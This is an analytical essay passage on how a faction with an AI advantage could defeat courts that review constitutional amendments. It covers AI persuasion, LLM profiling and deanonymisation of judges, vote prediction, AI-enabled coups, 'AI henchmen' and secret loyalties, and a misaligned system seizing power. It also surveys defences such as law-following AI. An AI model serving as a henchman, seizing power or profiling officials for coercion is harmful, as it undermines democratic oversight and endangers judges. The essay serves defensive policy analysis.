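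Automated personas are online accounts that AI operates as if they belonged to real people. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used such accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum, some of them describing invented experiences. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that coordinated personas could create a false impression of public consensus. Deputies about to elect a judge would be an obvious target, since they may be unable to tell a thousand worried constituents from one operator, though nobody has shown that this would change their votes.

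### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether conversations with 19 AI models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average, so detailed voter profiles may be less useful than campaigners hope.

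Voters' opinions of well-known politicians were harder to change in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Hause Lin and colleagues found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

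The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people would ignore a stranger's chatbot. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They estimated that persuading a voter could cost $48 to $74 with AI, compared with about $100 with conventional campaigning, but that conventional methods were still much easier to scale up.

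These studies tested attitudes to policies and candidates, not to courts. Opinions about courts may be easier to change, because most people think about judges less than about politicians. A campaign would also only need to persuade some people. In Driscoll and Nelson's second experiment, almost the whole penalty for attacking the Court came from the third of participants who respected it most. If a campaign made half of that third indifferent, the average penalty would fall from about 4 points to about 2. It is conjecture whether AI could do that, and whether the effect would survive replies from the other side.

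### Profiling judges and predicting their votes

The DAS needed agents to collect and sort material on judges. Language models can do part of this work from public text. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, showed that models could infer personal attributes such as location and income from Reddit comments with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues linked pseudonymous accounts to named people. In one test, their system identified up to 68 per cent of the accounts, with nine in ten of its matches correct.

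Judges tend to be careful about what they publish, but their relatives and former students may not be. A search that once required a team for each judge could cover a whole judiciary, including thousands of lower-court judges without bodyguards. Researchers have demonstrated the techniques on ordinary internet users, but their use to blackmail judges is still conjecture.

Statistical prediction could help an attacker decide which judges to pressure. If four judges on a court of nine seem certain to annul an amendment and three seem certain to uphold it, the attacker can concentrate on the other two. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017) that their model correctly predicted about 72 per cent of individual votes over two centuries, but for much of that period it was only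 about 5 percentage points more accurate than a simple rule of thumb. Constitutional cases about a government's survival are also rare, so a model has few similar votes to learn from. Even observers who knew the judges well misjudged how Alberto Pérez Dayán would vote in Mexico in 2024.

In March 2019, France banned the reuse of judges' and court clerks' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the ban, citing the risk that such profiling would put pressure on judges and lead litigants to choose their court strategically. But the ban also covers researchers who want to know whether a judge treats foreigners more harshly than colleagues do, which a French lawyer had tried to show in 2016 using deportation cases. An intelligence service willing to break the law can still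 run the same analysis in secret, so the ban may deter honest critics more than those who want to pressure judges.

### Defences and their cost in openness

Keeping judges' addresses and family details off the internet makes profiling harder. The United States passed a law for this purpose in 2022, named after Salas's murdered son, Daniel Anderl. Fix the Court's *What We Can Learn From Recent FOIAs to the U.S. Marshals Service* (2026) describes programmes that remove judges' personal information from the internet and reimburse them for home security systems. But journalists use property and family records to find conflicts of interest. The 2022 law sensibly exempts reporting on matters of public concern, though an attacker can present a smear as reporting. A reasonable compromise is to hide home addresses but keep judges' financial interests public.

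Physical protection limits openness less, but it is expensive. The federal judiciary requested $920.9 million for court security in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats* (2026). Funding does not always reach the judges under threat. According to the headline of an ABA Journal report, only the Supreme Court received new security funds as judges faced more threats.

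It also matters who controls judges' guards. The US Supreme Court has its own police, but other federal judges rely on the Marshals Service, which is part of the Justice Department, a frequent party in their cases. In Colombia, the DAS recruited people close to the judges, which is a reason to let courts choose and supervise their own protection.

Rapid correction works best against fabricated rulings and recordings, because a court can publish the original text or confirm within hours that a hearing never took place. It is much less useful when the public understands a ruling and dislikes it. Germany's Constitutional Court issued a press release in 1995 saying that it had misworded part of the crucifix decision, but the protests continued. Engst and Gschwend did find that reforms lost support when judges warned that the reforms would definitely threaten the court's independence, but the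 warning had less effect where trust in courts was low. Judges who comment too often also begin to look like the politicians their critics accuse them of being.

One defence is to hide how each judge voted. Italy's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice publish their rulings without dissents, so an attacker cannot be sure which judges to punish. Colombia went further in the 1990s and concealed the identities of judges who tried drug and terrorism cases. Peru did the same, and in 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Peru's "faceless judges" had denied defendants a fair trial, because defendants could not challenge the impartiality of a judge they could not identify.

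Unsigned rulings are more defensible, but they would have hidden Khanna's lone dissent in India and made it harder to detect the change in Polish judges' votes after 2015. Software may also reveal who wrote an unsigned ruling. William Li and colleagues reported in *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques to Determine Authorship in Unsigned Judicial Opinions* (2013) that their program identified who wrote US Supreme Court opinions from their writing style with 81 per cent accuracy. The program could not identify the other judges who voted for an opinion, so secrecy still protects them unless the ruling is unanimous.

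## What a faction with an AI advantage could do to these limits

An AI-advantaged faction is a political group whose AI capabilities far exceed those of its rivals and of the institutions meant to check it. It could be a governing party, a president's inner circle or a company with political allies. No such group is known to have used AI to defeat a court that reviews amendments, so claims about what one could do rest on research into persuasion, prediction and the automation of government work.

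What the faction could do depends largely on the size of its advantage. A faction with a modest lead has better tools for persuading voters, predicting behaviour and drafting laws, but it still governs through human officials. If the lead is large, its AI can do the work of the officials, soldiers and lawyers a government relies on, and its rivals have nothing comparable.

A faction with even a modest lead in AI may be able to do damage. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways AI could strengthen a US president: justifying emergency powers, enforcing laws automatically, flooding public debate, hiding security decisions from oversight, and applying the president's preferences throughout the bureaucracy. None requires AI that matches humans at everything. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise found that the features of AI systems that help authoritarian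 rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, do not depend on advanced AI. A faction in office may therefore gain more from controlling the state's data than from owning the best model.

### The argument for pessimism

1. A faction with a large enough lead can win a supermajority, or assemble one with legislators from other parties.
2. It can choose or replace the judges who review amendments.
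3. It needs fewer human helpers, so fewer people can stop it by refusing to take part.
4. Judicial limits on amendment therefore fail against it.

Hungary's government won a supermajority and reshaped its court without AI, and Poland's government captured a court without a supermajority. Only the claim about human helpers is new. Either captured judges or disobedient officials are enough to make a limit fail, so refuting one premise would not defeat the argument.

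However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction fail. Hungary's court could not stop Fidesz, but voters removed the party after sixteen years.

### Persuading a country or a few legislators

AI now persuades people in text conversations better than expert humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. The models moved opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.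 The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims a model can make, whether or not they are true.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lead in computing power also adds little. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that gain faded at the same rate, a faction with ten times its rivals' computing power would keep an edge of about a quarter of a point. Changing people's opinions on policy also doesn't necessarily change how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing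 petitions.

A faction with 40 per cent support is therefore unlikely to persuade enough voters to win two thirds of the seats. But a small shift in support can matter to a party already near that threshold, as Hungary's governing coalition was in 2014.

A faction may find it easier to reach a supermajority by recruiting individual opposition legislators than by winning enough seats in an election. Mexico's governing party needed only one opposition senator's vote to pass its judicial reform in 2024. A faction that could use AI to profile every legislator would have a better chance of finding one who was open to an offer or vulnerable to a threat.

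If all parties can use the same models, none has an advantage in persuasion, but the supplier might. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that companies that build persuasive AI could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The faction to worry about may then be a supplier or a party it supports.

### Choosing judges by their predicted votes

A faction that can appoint judges still has to guess how they will vote years later. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how well AI models can make such predictions for US Supreme Court justices. The models turned each justice's past opinions into a profile covering fourteen questions of legal philosophy, then used the profile, without the justice's name, to predict the answer that justice gave in a later case. The test contained equal numbers of majority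 opinions and dissents, so a model that ignored the profile would score 50 per cent.

The models averaged 62 per cent accuracy, and the best reached 71 per cent. They were right about 83 per cent of the majority opinions but only 41 per cent of the dissents. An older method described in *DRAssist* (2025) predicted 83 per cent of individual votes, but it used the votes of the other eight justices in the same case, which nobody has when choosing a candidate.

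Even weak predictions of how individual judges would rule can give a faction a good chance of controlling a court. Suppose that half of all candidates would uphold the faction's amendments and that its predictions are right 71 per cent of the time. If it fills all nine seats on a court with candidates it predicts will be favourable, and its errors are independent, the probability of a favourable majority is about 91 per cent.

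A party that appoints judges alone hardly needs AI to predict how candidates would rule, because it can choose people it already knows. Prediction could do more harm where judges need a two-thirds vote and therefore the opposition's consent, as in Germany. The party with better predictions could propose candidates who look moderate but would probably take its side on the few amendments it cares about. The opposition would approve them, and the two-thirds rule would protect the court less than it appeared to. An opposition with comparable tools could make the same predictions. Both sides would also have little evidence to work with, because few candidates have ever ruled on an amendment that would keep a government in power.

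### Fewer people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. They worry about AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into widely used systems, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that obey the law only when breaking it would get their superiors into trouble. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but no court can imprison software. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that government AI will not normally leak to the press. Press reporting can reveal pressure on courts, as when a magazine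 exposed the spying on Colombia's judges.

An unlawful operation is much less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a US military program that analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person involved in an unlawful operation has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 14 per cent with 2,000 people and about 98 per cent with 20.

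This is the strongest part of the pessimistic argument, but it assumes a large lead. Somebody still has to arrest opponents and guard the court building, and a government can automate a ministry's paperwork sooner than a police force. The faction would also depend on a new group, the engineers who run its AI, and it would have to trust the AI itself. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power, because they could not easily use humans to control it. That risk might make a prudent faction hesitate, but it would not protect the court if the faction went ahead.

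Officials and voters could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and that AI could gradually reduce this dependence, even without a sudden advance or a hostile system. This would weaken courts too, because politicians obey them mainly for fear of losing public support.

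### Many amendments and little time

AI could help a faction get around the wording of a limit. Lawyers need time to draft an amendment and check its effect on every other provision. With AI, a party could prepare a hundred technical amendments at once. One might change a quorum, another a filing deadline and a third the body that certifies election results. Each might pass a test like the one Germany's court used in 1970, even if together they made it impossible to challenge an election. Judges could respond by reviewing the amendments' combined effect, which the opposition could use AI to identify. Parliament would still have to vote on the amendments and observe any waiting period the constitution requires.

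Speed is more dangerous once an amendment has passed. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that AI could let an executive act before a court can issue an injunction, leaving the victims to sue afterwards. The court would still have jurisdiction, but it would be too late to prevent the harm. It may also be hard to prove which agency was behind an automated action.

An automated administration could have reassigned the pending cases of Poland's constitutional tribunal and locked its judges out of their files in the hours between the night-time swearing-in of new judges and the tribunal's ruling on their seats. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring that any amendment affecting courts or elections take effect only after 90 days, and by barring anyone from acting on it sooner. A court could hear an urgent case in that time.

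### Four conditions and one attacker

A limit on amendment works only if the law contains it, a court has jurisdiction to enforce it, the judges are willing to do so, and officials obey their ruling. If, for illustration, each condition has a 0.9 probability of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.7 each, it is about 0.24.

The conditions are not independent, because the same government may attack all of them. Suppose that one government in five attacks, and that during an attack each condition holds half the time:

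| Situation | Share of cases | Each condition holds | All four hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Average | | 90% | 81% |

Each condition still holds 90 per cent of the time on average, and the limit as a whole holds 81 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if the conditions were independent. But the limit is needed only during an attack, when it holds just 6 per cent of the time. A country's long record of obeying its constitutional court is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a faction attacked the court.

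Strengthening a single condition does little to protect the limit. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of holding during an attack, raising one to 90 per cent increases the chance that all hold only from 6 to 11 per cent. The attacker can also concentrate on the weakest condition. If it reduces that condition's chance to 10 per cent, the limit has at most a 10 per cent chance of holding, however strong the other three are.

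AI could add another way for separate institutions to fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of business use of language models through programming interfaces. If the court, the election commission and the opposition all rely on the same supplier, a faction that controls or pressures that supplier could weaken all of them at once.

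### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents, at least in government, to refuse illegal actions even when their superiors order them. An agent unsure whether an action was legal might predict how a court would rule on it, but it would have to ignore the possibility that someone would bribe or intimidate the judges.

The proposal is meant to prevent violations because punishing them afterwards works poorly against governments. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) list some of the reasons, including official immunity and the prospect of pardons.

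Suppose the court in the hypothetical republic with a two-term limit has annulled the amendment allowing a third term, and a law-following AI system prepares the ballots. The system would leave the president's name off even if the election commissioners wanted it on, so the limit would no longer depend on their courage. But if the party had packed the court and the new judges had upheld the amendment, the same system would print the name. AI that reliably follows court rulings therefore increases the incentive to capture a court. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues foresee that pressure on judges would grow if a single ruling could redirect every government agent, and suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first.

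Refusal also does little against officials who fail to act, which is how Poland's leaders kept judges off the tribunal and rulings out of the official gazette. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, which would help more in such cases. If the law required it, even ordinary software could publish each ruling in the gazette on receipt, which would have prevented the second of Poland's two problems.

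A harder problem for a law-following AI system arises when parliament and the court disagree about what the law is. Suppose parliament passes an amendment barring review of amendments, and the court annuls it, as India's Supreme Court did in 1980. A system that follows the constitution's text might obey parliament, while one that predicts court rulings would obey the judges. Participants in the 2025 workshop asked whether such a system should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose. Its designers would have to choose, and their choice could bind every government office on a question that split India's judges seven to six in 1973.

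A government could also replace an AI system that refuses its orders. In February 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use of its models, the US government designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*. The Pentagon had maintained that a restriction to "lawful use" was enough, but that restriction is only as strong as the body that decides what is lawful. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified agents, which would make it harder to replace a system with an obedient one. The certifying body would then need as much protection from capture as a court does.

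### Help for courts, and the value of delay

Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that AI strengthens whoever uses it, including judges and legislators. A court could use it to read a hundred amendments together and prepare an urgent ruling in days. An opposition party with few lawyers could use it to find the one clause that matters.

Careless use of AI would damage the court's reputation. According to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* (2026), two US federal judges withdrew inaccurate orders that their staff had drafted with AI, and the Senate's judiciary committee rebuked the judges. Courts also depend on other branches for money. A government with a large lead in AI could decline to pay for tools that would help judges resist it, so a court's access to AI needs legal protection like that often given to judges'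 salaries.

A required delay helps protect the constitution if the faction's advantage is temporary. Suppose its rivals will have comparable AI in twelve months, and the constitution requires two votes on an amendment with an election between them, which is two years away. The faction can pass the amendment once while it is ahead, but must then win the election on roughly equal terms. A second vote also helps because persuasion fades, and support created by a burst of AI messages may be mostly gone by then. The faction could send new messages before the election, but its opponents could answer with their own AI tools.

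A waiting period for amendments helps a faction whose AI lead is growing. If the faction's AI speeds up its AI research, it might be further ahead in two years and more able to do without human officials. The delay would still give opponents time to organise and officials time to refuse, but this would matter only while the faction still needed those officials.

### Rules that block needed change

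Fear of a faction with an AI advantage is a reason to entrench protections now, while no group has a decisive lead. But drafters know little about what AI will be able to do in twenty years, and an unamendable mistake is hard to undo. Portugal, for example, dropped its unamendable commitment to collective ownership through an amendment that a court might have annulled if someone had challenged it.

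Unamendable rules about AI could become outdated faster than those on other subjects. A permanent ban on automated decisions in government might protect citizens today but deny them better and fairer services later. A clause denying AI systems all legal rights would rule out a proposal discussed at the 2025 workshop to give AI agents secure property rights, so that agents with their own goals would have reason to trade with humans rather than fight them. Few countries would adopt that proposal now, but it is hard to justify forbidding every later generation to consider it.

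AI could also make entrenchment far more durable. Human institutions change over time because judges retire or change their minds and officials lose interest in old rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and enforce it for millions of years or longer. Exact copies of the original system could check its successors for any change in values. A constitution enforced this way would not be open to the kind of slow reinterpretation Norway's has had since 1814. A faction that held a supermajority for one year could make its own rules unamendable and leave AI to enforce them after the faction lost its majority.

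The safest rules to make permanent are those that let later majorities correct mistakes, such as regular elections, the right to organise against the government and a ban on entrenching AI enforcement. More specific rules about AI could expire unless parliament renews them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically shut down emergency AI systems, and independent boards that can withdraw permission earlier. Expiry works better for powers granted to a government than for limits on it, because a faction could wait for a limit to lapse and then block its renewal.

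Drafters can also make a rule unamendable for a fixed period. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution barred amendments to a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. That purpose was indefensible, but the same device could protect a rule about government AI for ten years and then leave it open to ordinary amendment. If the rule turned out badly, ten years might be too long to keep it. A faction with a growing lead might also outlast the protection.
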